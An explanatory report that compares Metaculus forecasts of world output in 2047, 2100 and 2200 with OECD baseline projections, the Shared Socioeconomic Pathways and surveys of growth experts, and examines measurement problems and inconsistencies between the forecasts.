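# Metaculus forecasts of gross world product in 2050 and 2100

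## What do the Metaculus questions ask, and what would their answers measure?

Gross world product (GWP), or world GDP, is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. It was roughly $85 trillion in 2020. Metaculus, a public website where volunteers put probabilities on future events, has collected forecasts of GWP in 2100 since July 2021. In October 2025, the median answer to Metaculus' *What will real Gross World Product be in 2100* (2021) was $396,000 trillion in 2020 dollars, about 4,700 times the output of 2020. The growth rates in the baseline projection of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, give a figure about a thousand times smaller.

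To judge between two such numbers, we need to know what each one measures, and for the Metaculus number we have to reconstruct some of that.

### Real output and exchange rates

Statisticians use prices to add up goods and services as different as bread, haircuts and software, so a figure for gross world product (GWP) depends on which prices they use and how they convert currencies. Real GWP is corrected for inflation, so it does not change if every price doubles and everything else stays the same.

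There are two common ways to convert currencies. Market exchange rates turn rupees into dollars at roughly the rate a bank would give. Purchasing power parity (PPP) uses the rate at which the two currencies buy the same things at home. PPP gives a larger world total because many services are cheap in poor countries. Statistics Times' *Gross World Product* (2024) gives the International Monetary Fund's projection for 2024 as $109.73 trillion at market rates and 183.95 trillion "international dollars" at PPP, or 68% more. Statistics Times' *World GDP per capita* (2025) gives figures per person for 2025 of $14,554 at market rates and 25,955 international dollars at PPP.

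### How Metaculus collects a forecast

According to Metaculus's user guide, forecasters answer a question about a quantity by spreading probability over a range rather than entering a single number. They do this by combining up to five bell-shaped (logistic) curves, each with its own weight. For 2100, a forecaster might use a large curve for a continuation of present trends and a smaller one, at much higher values, for an economy that AI has transformed. If an end of the range is open, forecasters can also place probability beyond it. The range for 2047 runs from $50 trillion to $100,000 trillion, with both ends open.

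Metaculus combines individual forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. It shows this median with the 25th and 75th percentiles. The interquartile range between them should contain the outcome half the time.

The median of $396,000 trillion is easy to misread on so wide a scale. Half of the probability lies on either side of it, but the average would be much higher because the largest outcomes dominate an average. *Metaculus and medians* argues that, for the same reason, the values displayed for two questions on the 2022 monkeypox outbreak were four to seven times too low.

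The limits of a question's range can also distort the displayed median. One version of Metaculus' *What will real Gross World Product be in 2200* (2021) has a range that starts at 10¹⁵ trillion dollars. Its 11 forecasters had put 75.8% of their probability below that floor, so the page showed the floor as the median. Another version with the same title has a range that ends at 10¹⁵ trillion dollars, and its median was 1.09 million trillion dollars, nearly a billion times lower. Both readings are undated.

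### The four questions

Besides the question on 2100, three others bear on the size of the world economy in the coming decades. Metaculus' *What will real Gross World Product be in 2047* (2020) is the oldest and covers the total in a single year. Metaculus' *What will be the Gross World Product* (2022) covers 2025, 2030, 2035 and two other years, the last of which is probably in the mid-2040s, judging by its resolution date. *What will world real GDP growth per capita be*, by the Metaculus user RyanBeck (2022), covers the growth rate per person for years including 2032, 2052 and 2122.

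| Question | Opened | Unit | Forecasters (date of count) | Scheduled resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWP in 2100 | 6 July 2021 | trillions of 2020 US dollars | 27 (October 2025) | 20 January 2100 |
| GWP in 2047 | 24 June 2020 | trillions of 2020 US dollars | 52 (undated) | 19 January 2048 |
| GWP in several years | 1 August 2022 | trillions of 2020 US dollars | 13 (October 2025) | 1 July 2046 |
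| Growth of real world GDP per person | 19 October 2022 | percent a year | 73 (October 2025) | 2 August 2123 |

Metaculus appears to have no question on GWP in 2050. The closest question for that year, *What will be the China-to-USA GDP ratio in 2050?* (emilowk), concerns the relative size of two economies, so the questions on GWP in 2047 and 2052 have to serve as substitutes. The year 2047 may have been chosen because of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a statistical study of economic history that appeared nine days before the 2047 question opened. In Roodman's model, the median year in which GWP explodes is 2047, though the match could be chance.

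The resolution date for the 2100 question is odd too, because nobody will know on 20 January 2100 what the world produced that year. The 2047 question, by contrast, resolves after the year is over. This probably doesn't matter, since Metaculus says that listed resolution dates are often approximate, and one year makes little difference over eighty.

### What would settle them

The titles of the three questions on total GWP give the unit as "2020 USD" or "2020 US$" and don't mention PPP. Forecasters evidently read this as dollars at market exchange rates. In October 2025 the sidebar of RyanBeck's question showed a community prediction of $101 trillion for GWP in 2025, which equals $85 trillion plus five years of growth at 3.5%. Any sensible prediction at PPP would have exceeded $150 trillion.

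The titles also don't specify who supplies the final number. If a source disappears or becomes inadequate, Metaculus' administrators try to replace it with a functional equivalent. They resolve the question as Ambiguous if the outcome remains unclear, and annul it if it rests on a broken assumption. Nobody receives a score in either case. A usable answer for 2100 therefore requires that some institution still publishes world output in a form that can be related to 2020 dollars.

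The growth question comes from a tournament that Metaculus ran with Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics. The tournament asked for forecasts 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead. According to Metaculus' report on the tournament, its questions typically resolve to the first credible figure from Our World in Data, regardless of later revisions. If the data series ends, Metaculus may use another credible source or resolve the question as Ambiguous.

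Most questions in the tournament resolve as Ambiguous if humanity goes extinct or developed society ends, so forecasters can ignore those outcomes. The typical wording sets the thresholds at a population below 5% of its previous peak and a world GDP below $100 billion in 2021 dollars at PPP. The report lists two exceptions, population and GDP, but explains only the first. On the population question, forecasters who feared extinction could assign probability to fewer than 500 million people, and in late 2022 they gave that outcome a 16% probability for 2122.

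The exception is harder to interpret for GDP per person, because with nobody alive, output per person is zero divided by zero. A collapse with survivors would give a negative growth rate. If forecasters took the exception literally, their growth forecasts include outcomes such as collapse that most of the tournament's other forecasts exclude, and the median is lower than it would be if they had assumed that civilisation survives. On the separate GWP questions, extinction would mean an output of zero, which for 2047 is below the range's open lower bound. But forecasters have less incentive to allow for extinction, because none of them would be alive to receive points.

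### From totals to growth rates

Two of these quantities, a total in dollars and a rate in percent, become comparable through the compound annual growth rate. This is the constant yearly rate that would turn a starting value into a final value over *n* years:

g = (Y_end / Y_start)^(1/n) − 1

For the 2100 median, Y_end is 396,000, Y_start is 85 and n is 80. The ratio is about 4,659 and its eightieth root is 1.111, so g is 11.1% a year. A mistake about exchange rates would change this result only modestly. If the starting value were 1.68 times as large, which is the PPP ratio for 2024, the rate would be 10.4%. The rate is an average over the whole period, so an economy that grew by 3% a year until 2060 and by 20% a year after that would reach about the same total.

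The growth forecast for 2052 seems to be an average over the three decades from 2022, not the growth in 2052 alone. Metaculus' report calls it a compound annual growth rate and says that reaching a world GDP per person of about $60,000 in 2052, in 2017 international dollars, would require growth of 4.2% a year. Thirty years of growth at that rate would multiply income by 3.44, which implies a starting point near $17,500, about the world average in 2022.

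Another figure in the same report fails this check. The report says some forecasters calculated a growth rate "as high as 40% through 2122", with output per person reaching 78,000 times its current level. But a 78,000-fold increase over a century takes only 12% growth a year, while 40% a year would multiply output per person about 400 trillion times. Either one of the two numbers is wrong or the 40% applies to a much shorter period.

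GWP growth also differs from growth in income per person by roughly the population growth rate. If income per person rises by 4% a year and population by 0.3%, GWP rises by 1.04 × 1.003 − 1, or about 4.3%.

### What is a 2020 dollar in 2100?

Correcting for inflation works fairly well when products and relative prices change slowly. It may not work well over eighty years of fast technical change, in which case "2020 dollars" has several defensible meanings.

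An imaginary world makes only haircuts and computation. In 2020 it produces 50 units of each at $1 per unit, so total output is $100. In 2100 it produces 100 haircuts, still at $1 each, and 500,000 units of computation at $0.0002 each. People then spend $100 on each good, and we assume that each good accounted for half of all spending throughout the period. Real output has grown, but how much depends on the method used to calculate it.

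| Method | Output in 2100, in "2020 dollars" | Growth since 2020 | Average yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value the quantities of 2100 at the prices of 2020 | $500,100 | 5,001-fold | 11.2% |
| Chain-weighted index | about $14,100 | 141-fold | 6.4% |
| Correct spending in 2100 by the price of the 2020 basket | about $400 | 4-fold | 1.7% |

The first method values each unit of computation at $1, its price when computation was scarce. The last method takes the $200 that people spend in 2100 and adjusts it for the fall in prices. The basket that cost $100 in 2020 costs $50.01 in 2100, so each dollar buys about twice as much. Chain-weighting compares each year only with the year before, weights each good's growth by its current share of spending, and multiplies the yearly steps together. With equal shares, the result is the square root of 2 × 10,000, or about 141.

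The quantities of haircuts and computation are the same in all three rows, so two forecasters could agree on both quantities and still report totals that differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The example is deliberately extreme, but the forecast is extreme too, and the growth rate in the example's first row nearly equals the rate implied by the 2100 median.

Many statistical offices now chain their real GDP series, so the year in the label fixes only the scale. That makes the middle row the most likely reading of the Metaculus unit. Chaining also handles new products better, because a product invented in 2070 has a price in 2071 but none in 2020. Chained growth still depends on how people divide their spending, so a good that becomes almost free can contribute almost nothing to measured growth, however much of it people use. If computation's share of spending fell steadily from half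 to 1%, the same physical quantities would give about 18-fold growth, or 3.6% a year.

According to Metaculus' summary of comments on 2052, the tournament's forecasters expected automation to raise productivity but thought that deflation might offset the gains in GDP terms if many goods and services became cheaper. Taken literally, this describes output in current dollars, since real GDP already corrects for falling prices. The point also applies to real GDP if the cheaper goods' share of spending falls. According to the report's summary for 2025, how chain-weighted growth would respond to a technology such as AI is difficult to predict beyond a short horizon.

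### Whose output counts

GDP covers final goods, meaning what people consume and what firms or governments invest in for later production. The economist Anton Korinek saw a difficulty with this in *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of Tom Davidson's report on whether world growth could reach 30% a year, and asked "growth in what?" A new server farm counts toward GDP as a capital good, but most of the energy and maintenance that an AI system then uses is an intermediate input and isn't added to GDP separately. If AI systems bid up the price of energy, real human GDP might even fall.

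Korinek illustrates this with two trading islands. Humans on one island sell oil to AIs on the other in exchange for marvellous services, and the AIs' technology doubles every year. Human GDP rises only modestly, because those services are a small part of what the humans consume and higher energy prices cancel part of the benefit. Meanwhile, a measure of the AIs' own economy nearly doubles each year. Korinek regards an AI take-off alongside a fairly stagnant measured economy as one of the central scenarios. This scenario seems to require that the AI economy mostly buys inputs it uses up in operation, such as energy. If it put most of its output into new data centres and power plants for the human-owned economy, that investment would appear in GWP.

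Figures per person also depend on who counts as a person. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be world GDP per capita* (2024), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, restricts the count to "biological humans only". The tournament's typical fine print defines humans as beings similar enough to typical humans of 2022 to reproduce with them, using only medical help that could have been available in 1900.

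## What does the community forecast, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

Metaculus forecasters think the world economy will probably grow faster between 2020 and 2047 than the roughly 3% a year of recent decades, if the unit is 2020 dollars at market exchange rates. In February 2025, the median forecast for gross world product in 2047 was $348 trillion, from 52 forecasters, with half of the probability between $191 trillion and $1,115 trillion. Starting from $85 trillion in 2020, gross world product would have to grow 3.0% a year to reach the lower quartile, 5.4% to reach the median and 10.0% to reach the upper quartile.

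The forecasters also give a 4.6% chance that output will be below $50 trillion, a fall of at least two-fifths from 2020, and a 5.4% chance that it will be above $100,000 trillion. Output was about $101 trillion in 2025, so reaching the higher figure would take growth of about 37% a year until 2047. The 5.4% chance of such high output adds at least $5,400 trillion to the mean of the distribution, an amount about 15 times the median.

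The table gives the forecasts in trillions of 2020 dollars. The values for 2025 to 2035 are from Metaculus' question on several years, as listed beside RyanBeck's question.

| Year | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Yearly growth from 2020 at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | October 2025 | 13 | – | 101 | – | 3.5% |
| 2030 | October 2025 | 13 | – | 129 | – | 4.3% |
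| 2035 | October 2025 | 13 | – | 175 | – | 4.9% |
| 2047 | February 2025 | 52 | 191 | 348 | 1,115 | 5.4% |
| 2047 | June 2026 | 54 | – | 311 | – | 4.9% |
| 2100 | October 2025 | 27 | – | 396,000 | – | 11.1% |
| 2200 | December 2024 | 20 | 5,740 | 1.09 million | 95.2 billion | 5.4% |

For 2100, Metaculus showed a median without quartiles, and the figure predates all of the AI progress of 2026. The forecasts with data from 2026 moved in different directions. The median for 2047 fell by about a tenth between February 2025 and June 2026, but the median on the Metaculus question *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030* (Barnett, 2020) rose from 3.79% in November 2025 to 4.39% in June 2026. The number of forecasters on that question stayed at 36, so the rise probably came from people revising their forecasts.

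### The path of growth

We can join the medians to get a rough growth path, though it may not match any single forecaster's view. Growth would average 5.0% a year from 2025 to 2030, 6.3% from 2030 to 2035, 5.9% from 2035 to 2047 and 14.2% from 2047 to 2100. At 14.2% a year, the world economy would double about every five years.

Several other questions are about when growth will speed up. Kiely (2020) asked whether world output would double within a four-year interval before 2050, which would take average growth of 18.9% a year over those four years. The community's probability on Metaculus rose from 34% in December 2024 to 43% in October 2025, while the number of forecasters rose from 91 to 92. In December 2024, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 5% to 50%.

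A milder acceleration would be a decade in which growth averages more than 6% a year. In June 2025, the median forecast on the Metaculus question *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%* (2020) was December 2052, with quartiles at December 2037 and 2123. Forecasters gave a 20.2% probability to a date after 2170. A year later, the median had moved by one month.

A list beside Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) includes a forecast for the most extreme kind of growth, a year with output 30% above that of every earlier year. In October 2025, the median date that 114 forecasters gave for the first such year was January 2055, with quartiles of December 2035 and 2123. The median date for a 6% decade is nearly the same, which suggests that many forecasters expect growth either to stay ordinary or to jump, with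 little in between.

The forecast for the last of these questions is hard to reconcile with the others. In December 2024, the median date for Metaculus' *When will Gross World Product exceed 1 quadrillion USD* ($1,000 trillion) was April 2076, with quartiles at September 2056 and March 2100. The title doesn't specify real or nominal dollars. The median implies growth of 4.5% a year from 2020 in real dollars, but if the figure is nominal and inflation is 2.5%, real growth is only about 2%. Even if the figure is in real dollars, output would then have to grow about 28% a year for 24 years, a 396-fold rise, to meet the 2100 median.

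### Income per person

Metaculus' report on the Our World in Data tournament gives some of the reasoning behind the growth forecasts. It draws on comments from nearly 20 "Pro Forecasters", whom Metaculus picks from the most accurate 2% of its users. For 2032, their most common forecast was business as usual. For 2052, they thought a "light take-off" was possible through automation, cheaper energy and better health and education. Some expected $60,000 per person, which would require growth of 4.2% a year.

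The forecasters' expectations for 2122 are hard to reconcile. They generally expected most countries to have economies as advanced as Scandinavia's today. If that refers to income, it means three or four times the 2022 world average, or growth of a little over 1% a year. But some forecasters calculated a 78,000-fold rise, which would bring output per person to roughly $1.4 billion a year. The median forecast for GWP in 2100 lies between these extremes, at $44 million per person for a population of 9 billion.

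### Do the forecasts fit together?

Medians from different questions don't have to form a plausible path. But if one event can't happen without another, its forecast probability must be no higher than the other's.

Two other Metaculus questions help to apply the rule. On *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be*, 52 forecasters in August 2026 gave a median of 11.3% for the fastest year of growth this century, with quartiles of 7.2% and 28.9%. *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) is about the economist's bet that output will not reach 30% above its previous peak in any year before 2043. In November 2025, 43 forecasters gave him an 85% chance of winning.

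| Event | Probability | Event that it implies | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP above $1,000 trillion in 2047 | over 25% (February 2025) | GWP passes $1,000 trillion before September 2056 | 25% (December 2024) |
| A year 30% above all earlier ones by December 2035 | 25% (October 2025) | The same by January 2043 | 15% (November 2025) |
| A year 30% above all earlier ones by January 2055 | 50% (October 2025) | Growth of 30% in some year of the century | under 25% (August 2026) |
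| GWP of at least $396,000 trillion in 2100 | 50% (October 2025) | Growth of at least 11.7% in some year of the century | just under 50% (August 2026) |

All four pairs break the rule, the third by the widest margin. In the second pair, forecasters gave 15% on Caplan's bet, but the date question implies about 35% by January 2043 if the risk builds up evenly between the forecast's first quartile and its median. The violation in the last pair looks small but is serious, because growth has to *average* 11.7% from 2025 on to reach the 2100 median. If the fastest year of the century only just reached that rate, every other year for 75 years would have to match it.

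Differences in who answered explain much of this. The upper quartile for growth in the century's fastest year fell from 76.1% in February 2025, when 46 people had forecast, to 30.1% in November, when 51 had. The two versions of the question on GWP in 2200 give an even cleaner comparison. In December 2024, the 20 forecasters on the first version gave a 10.1% chance of output above 10¹⁵ trillion dollars. In February 2025, the 11 on the second gave a 24.2% chance.

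The 2100 median may also be unusually unstable. Forecasters on the quadrillion question give a 25% chance that GWP won't have passed $1,000 trillion by March 2100. Those on the 2100 question give a 50% chance that it will be above $396,000 trillion. If both forecasts are right, only 25% of the probability lies in the wide range between those values. If that 25% is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, moving five percentage points of probability from above the median to below $1,000 trillion would cut the median to about $120,000 trillion. With 27 forecasters, a few newcomers could cause that shift. The implied growth rate would still be 9.5% a year, so the rate is more stable than the total.

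The same instability probably explains the odd step from 2100 to 2200. The two medians imply growth of only 1.0% a year in the 22nd century, after 11.1% a year in the eighty years before. This could also be a burst of growth that runs into limits, and some of the tournament's forecasters did speculate that people would already have invented most basic technologies by 2122. Metaculus' *What will be the largest real Gross World Product* (2021), which covers the next billion years, is compatible with that reading. In an undated forecast, 13 forecasters put 54% on a peak above 10¹⁵ trillion dollars, which an economy growing at 1% a year would reach from the 2200 median in about 2,100 years.

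Still, if forecasters shared a belief in a plateau, the twin questions for 2200 should have similar distributions, and they don't. The upper quartile for 2200, $95.2 billion trillion, is also far above a plateau at the level of 2100. A different mix of forecasters is the simpler explanation.

### Incentives and track record

A forecaster who was 30 when the 2100 question opened will be 109 when it resolves, and so loses almost nothing by being careless. The long wait also made it hard for the tournament's organisers to reward accuracy. When Metaculus announced the tournament, it offered accuracy prizes only for forecasts one and three years ahead, with $8,000 for each horizon. For forecasts 10, 30 and 100 years ahead, it offered $4,000 for good written comments, which rewards persuasive arguments whether or not the forecasts are accurate.

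Forecasters also have little incentive to update old forecasts. Giving recent forecasts more weight helps little on a question that few people visit, because even the recent ones can be several years old. Forecasts for nearby years show some sign of this. In November 2025, the quartile range for world GDP at the end of 2025 was still $140 trillion to $171 trillion. On Metaculus' *What will be the World GDP in 2028* (2018), the range was $99.7 trillion to $130.5 trillion in 2010 dollars when there were 97 forecasters, and it was almost unchanged in November 2025, when there were 98. World output rarely changes by more than a few percent in a year, so ranges this wide mean that many forecasters had not returned to update their forecasts, or that they disagreed about which statistical series to use. Part of the spread therefore has little to do with the future of the economy.

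Metaculus has a respectable short-range record on AI. Its staff scored 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and found that the community's average squared error (Brier score) was 0.207. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 88 numerical questions, the community scored 0.096 on a similar measure for whole distributions, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the permitted range. An even spread is easy to beat, though, and the community had been overconfident on the numerical questions where it did worst. Metaculus has also existed only since 2015, so it has no resolved forecasts from which to judge its accuracy over 25 years, let alone 75.

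Evidence from elsewhere on the accuracy of long-range forecasts is limited. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reviewed past forecasting exercises and found little to learn from them, because the forecasts were often too vague to check, seldom included probabilities, and mostly lacked a simple baseline method for comparison.

One of the few exceptions is a set of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored up to 25 years later in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. Accuracy fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on topics where specialists had no advantage at short range.

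This is modest encouragement at best for forecasts of world output. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they acknowledge that the samples were small and the forecasters rushed. In the larger project that produced the data, experts forecasting macroeconomic indicators had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of base rates, even over one to five years. The 2100 question concerns a macroeconomic indicator at three times the longest horizon in their study, and the median forecast implies that growth will depart from the base rate.

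Forecasters have recently underestimated the speed of AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Some questions were about language models' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, specialists had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that the models achieved, while superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records, had assigned 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

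High growth forecasts alone don't show that the Metaculus community is too excited about AI. But although AI's capabilities were surprising, world output grew at an ordinary pace over the same years, so someone who had predicted AI test scores perfectly in 2022 would have learned little from them about GDP in 2025.

### The case for using them

Despite these faults, the 2047 distribution shows how much probability forecasters put on collapse, ordinary growth and explosive growth, which a single projected path does not. Readers can therefore disagree with each part separately. Metaculus also keeps dated, numerical forecasts, which were missing from most of the exercises that Open Philanthropy reviewed. The contradictions in the table above are visible only because forecasters gave probabilities.

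The forecasters also consider outcomes that official projections tend to leave out. In its tournament report, Metaculus gives existential risks and a technological singularity as examples, and says this is one reason its forecasts are usually less conservative than those from other sources. The 5.4% probability of output above $100,000 trillion in 2047 is uncertain, and the contradictions between questions suggest it could be several times too high or too low. But a projection that omits this outcome gives planners no probability for it, and assuming the probability is zero would also need justification.

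## How do the forecasts compare with conventional projections?

Conventional projections of future world output are far below the Metaculus medians. At the growth rates in the OECD's baseline, output would be about $172 trillion in 2047. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters' lower quartile for 2047 was $191 trillion, so they thought output was more than 75% likely to exceed the OECD-based figure.

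### How the OECD model works

The OECD revises its long-run scenarios every two or three years. Guillemette (2025), in *OECD global long-run economic scenarios*, presents the first edition that runs to 2100; the previous ones stopped at 2060. The model covers the whole world economy, with 139 countries modelled individually. For each of them it calculates potential output, roughly what the economy can produce when it uses its workers and capital at a normal rate, from a Cobb-Douglas production function:

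Y = K^0.33 × (E × L)^0.67

Y is output, K is the capital stock (including housing), L is employment and E is labour efficiency, meaning how much effective work each worker does. Doubling both capital and effective labour doubles output, because the exponents sum to one, but doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%.

In the model, employment depends on the United Nations' population projections and on trends in who works at what age. Investment adjusts slowly until the capital stock is worth 3.4 years of output, the historical average in advanced countries.

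The model assumes that technical progress raises labour efficiency by 1% a year everywhere, and that countries below the US level also catch up. A country with average scores for the rule of law, economic globalisation and price stability closes about 1.3% of its remaining gap each year, so closing half the gap takes more than fifty years. In sub-Saharan Africa the rate is only about 0.7% a year. The model also carries forward each country's recent unexplained growth, which fades with a half-life of about six years, and subtracts climate damage.

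Global labour efficiency grows by an average of 1.3% a year until 2050. Technical progress adds 1.0 percentage points and catch-up 0.6, while fading momentum subtracts 0.2 and climate damage 0.1.

### Why the model cannot produce explosive growth

The production function can be rearranged to show output as a multiple of effective labour:

Y = (K/Y)^0.49 × E × L

Once the ratio of capital to output stabilises, output in this model can grow only as fast as labour efficiency and employment combined. Neither responds to output, because a richer world doesn't do more research to speed up technological progress and machines can't add to the labour input, L. Models of AI-driven growth produce explosive growth through feedback from output to research or labour.

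Under these assumptions, world output could rise at most roughly 15-fold between 2025 and 2100, whereas the Metaculus median of October 2025 implies a 3,900-fold rise. Full catch-up with the United States would multiply world output by five, on a generous estimate. Technical progress of 1% a year for 75 years would multiply it by another 2.1. Growth in the working-age population currently adds about 1.2 percentage points a year to output growth, and this contribution disappears by the early 2080s. If it declines in a straight line, it would multiply output by about 1.4.

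With everything else in the baseline unchanged, technical progress would have to run at about 11% a year, instead of 1%, to reach that median. Guillemette bases the 1% on the growth of labour efficiency in the large advanced economies over roughly the past thirty years. Before 2019 the OECD used 1.5%, and going back to that figure would raise output in 2100 by about 45%. The paper's six scenarios all use 1% and differ only in climate damage and the energy transition, so the spread between them does not reflect uncertainty about technical progress.

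### The baseline in dollars

In the baseline scenario of Guillemette's *New OECD long-run scenarios focus on the trade-off between carbon mitigation*, world output growth slows from about 2.9% a year now to 2.7% in the early 2030s and 2.1% in the early 2040s, then stays at around 1.3% in the second half of the century. Most of the slowdown comes from slower growth in the working-age population. China, which now supplies almost a third of global growth, contributes nothing by the late 2050s.

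The following path applies these rates to the 2025 gross world product of about $101 trillion in 2020 dollars. The rates for 2035–2040 and 2045–2050 are interpolations.

| Period | Yearly growth | Output at the end, trillions of 2020 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2030 | 2.9% | 117 |
| 2030–2035 | 2.7% | 133 |
| 2035–2040 | 2.4% | 150 |
| 2040–2045 | 2.1% | 166 |
| 2045–2050 | 1.7% | 181 |
| 2050–2100 | 1.3% | 345 |

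On this path the world reaches in 2100 roughly the output that Metaculus forecasters, in February 2025, gave as their median for 2047.

These totals are probably a little too high. The OECD weights countries by PPP, so poorer countries, many of which are growing faster than rich ones, count for more than they would at market exchange rates. If growth at market exchange rates were 0.3 percentage points lower every year, output would be about $168 trillion in 2050 and $277 trillion in 2100. That would put the baseline further below the Metaculus lower quartile for 2047.

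Climate damage changes the projection more, but still by much less than the gap with Metaculus. Guillemette estimates that warming already lowers world output by about 1¾% and will lower it by nearly 9% in 2100. With a steeper damage curve, the loss is 8% today and 36% in 2100. Today's output already reflects the 8% loss, so the additional damage takes output from 92% to 64% of what it would be without warming. This would reduce projected world output in 2100 to about $260 trillion.

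### The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways

Climate researchers built the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) to cover a wider range of futures than a single baseline. The SSPs are five storylines with population and GDP figures to 2100. In 2025 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria, released updated figures that, according to its *Basic Drivers* (2025), take account of the pandemic and other recent events.

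The table gives the original population figures from JGCRI's *GCAM Shared-Socioeconomic Pathways*, the documentation of an American climate-economy model. The last column follows Hausfather's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026).

| Pathway | Storyline | Population in 2100, original | Effect of the update on world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Sustainability | 6.9 billion | Lower |
| SSP2 | Middle of the road | 9.0 billion | About the same |
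| SSP3 | Regional rivalry | 12.7 billion | Slightly higher |
| SSP4 | Inequality | 9.3 billion | Slightly higher |
| SSP5 | Fossil-fuelled development | 7.4 billion | Lower |

The update also raised projected population in nearly every pathway, to 9.9 billion in SSP2. Projected income per person in 2100 is therefore 10% to 25% lower than before in most pathways.

In the original figures, SSP3 had the slowest growth and SSP5 the fastest. Hausfather (2018), in *How 'Shared Socioeconomic Pathways' explore future climate change*, gives income per person in 2100 as around $20,000 in SSP3 and $140,000 in SSP5. Multiplying by population gives a world GDP of about $250 trillion in SSP3 and $1,040 trillion in SSP5, in 2005 dollars at PPP. Adjusting the SSP5 figure for US inflation, as Hausfather does to compare it with the update, raises it to about $1,280 trillion. The update lowered SSP5, so this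 is an upper bound for the new version.

Hausfather's article also gives average world GDP growth of 1.8% to 3.4% a year, and output in 2100 of four to ten times the 2010 level. The upper figures don't match, because 3.4% a year for ninety years is a 20-fold rise. The comparison below uses the growth rates, which favour the SSPs.

Three teams turned the storylines into GDP figures, and IIASA recommends using all three sets to see how much the method matters. For anyone who can use only one, it offers the OECD team's figures as an "illustrative" case, but warns against treating it as the central case.

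The OECD team's model resembles the one behind the baseline, but each country catches up with its own frontier, at a speed that depends on its openness to trade. The model also tracks income from oil and gas. In *Updating the economic projections of the SSPs*, Dellink, Chateau and colleagues (2024) stress that the results are not official OECD projections.

The second team, from IIASA and the Vienna University of Economics and Business, puts more weight on education. In *GDP Projections under the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, Crespo Cuaresma and Zellmann (2024) divide workers into two age groups and four levels of schooling, and estimate what each contributes using data on 171 countries from 1970 to 2019. They model productivity as depending on the education of the workforce and the distance from the technological frontier. A third team, Koch and Leimbach (2023) at the Potsdam Institute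 for Climate Impact Research, made its own revision in *SSP economic growth projections*, adding new national accounts, new PPP rates and the effects of the pandemic.

Expanding education can raise growth for decades, but the expansion must end once everyone goes to university. So in the second team's projections, as in the OECD's, growth returns to ordinary rates once countries have caught up.

### The projections side by side

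The table uses growth rates and multiples of the 2020 level because the dollar figures are based on different price years and exchange rates. In the SSP rows, each pathway grows from 2020 onwards at its average rate for 2010–2100.

| Projection | Yearly growth, 2020–2100 | 2047 (2020 = 1) | 2050 (2020 = 1) | 2100 (2020 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, steep climate damage | 1.4% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
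| OECD baseline | 1.8% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Slowest original SSP (SSP3) | 1.8% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Fastest original SSP (SSP5) | 3.4% | 2.5 | 2.7 | 14.5 |
| Metaculus lower quartile (February 2025) | – | 2.2 | – | – |
| Metaculus median (February 2025 for 2047, October 2025 for 2100) | 11.1% | 4.1 | – | 4,659 |

Growth slows over the century in every SSP, so assuming a constant rate makes the SSP figures for 2047 and 2050 somewhat too low and those for 2100 too high. SSP5, the fastest conventional scenario, therefore falls within the middle half of the Metaculus distribution for 2047. A reader who finds SSP5 plausible would not disagree much with the Metaculus forecast for mid-century.

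For 2100, by contrast, the Metaculus median is about 320 times the output in SSP5, and the comparison in dollars gives a similar ratio. Nearly all of the disagreement is about growth after mid-century, when the OECD projects that it will slow to 1.3% a year and the Metaculus medians imply an average of about 14%.

### Projections with probabilities

Comparisons with scenarios are of limited value because the scenarios have no stated probabilities. Hausfather reports that the developers of the new climate scenarios did not assign any and accept that the future may fall outside their range. *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy* (Liu and McKibbin, 2025) explains why economists work this way. A forecaster can put a confidence interval around a trend for a few years and check it against the outcome, but over many decades the interval becomes so wide that it is of little use. Modellers therefore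 work out what would follow from particular assumptions instead.

*Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) surveyed experts on growth and compared their answers with a statistical model. The experts' median forecast for growth in world GDP per person between 2010 and 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the distribution is bell-shaped, there is a 5% chance of growth above 3.9% a year. Growth of 3.9% a year would multiply income per person about 21-fold over eighty years.

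If the population is 9 billion in 2100, the Metaculus median implies that income per person will grow by about 10.9% a year. That is eight standard deviations above the expert survey's median. This distance shouldn't be converted into a literal probability, because a bell curve fitted to the middle of a distribution is a poor guide to its far tail. Even so, the Metaculus figure is far above the experts' range, which was wide by the standards of their field.

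Müller, Stock and Watson used a purely statistical model of incomes in 113 countries since 1900 and also found very wide uncertainty a century ahead. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, combined their model with a survey of experts to produce probabilistic projections. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) compares these with the SSPs for the United States, and all of the SSP growth paths fall within the institute's long-run distribution. The five SSPs therefore don't cover the full range of even conventional uncertainty. But the data since 1900 include no period in which the world economy grew by 10% a year for decades, so a model fitted to them has little basis for estimating how likely such growth is.

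### Are the conventional projections too high?

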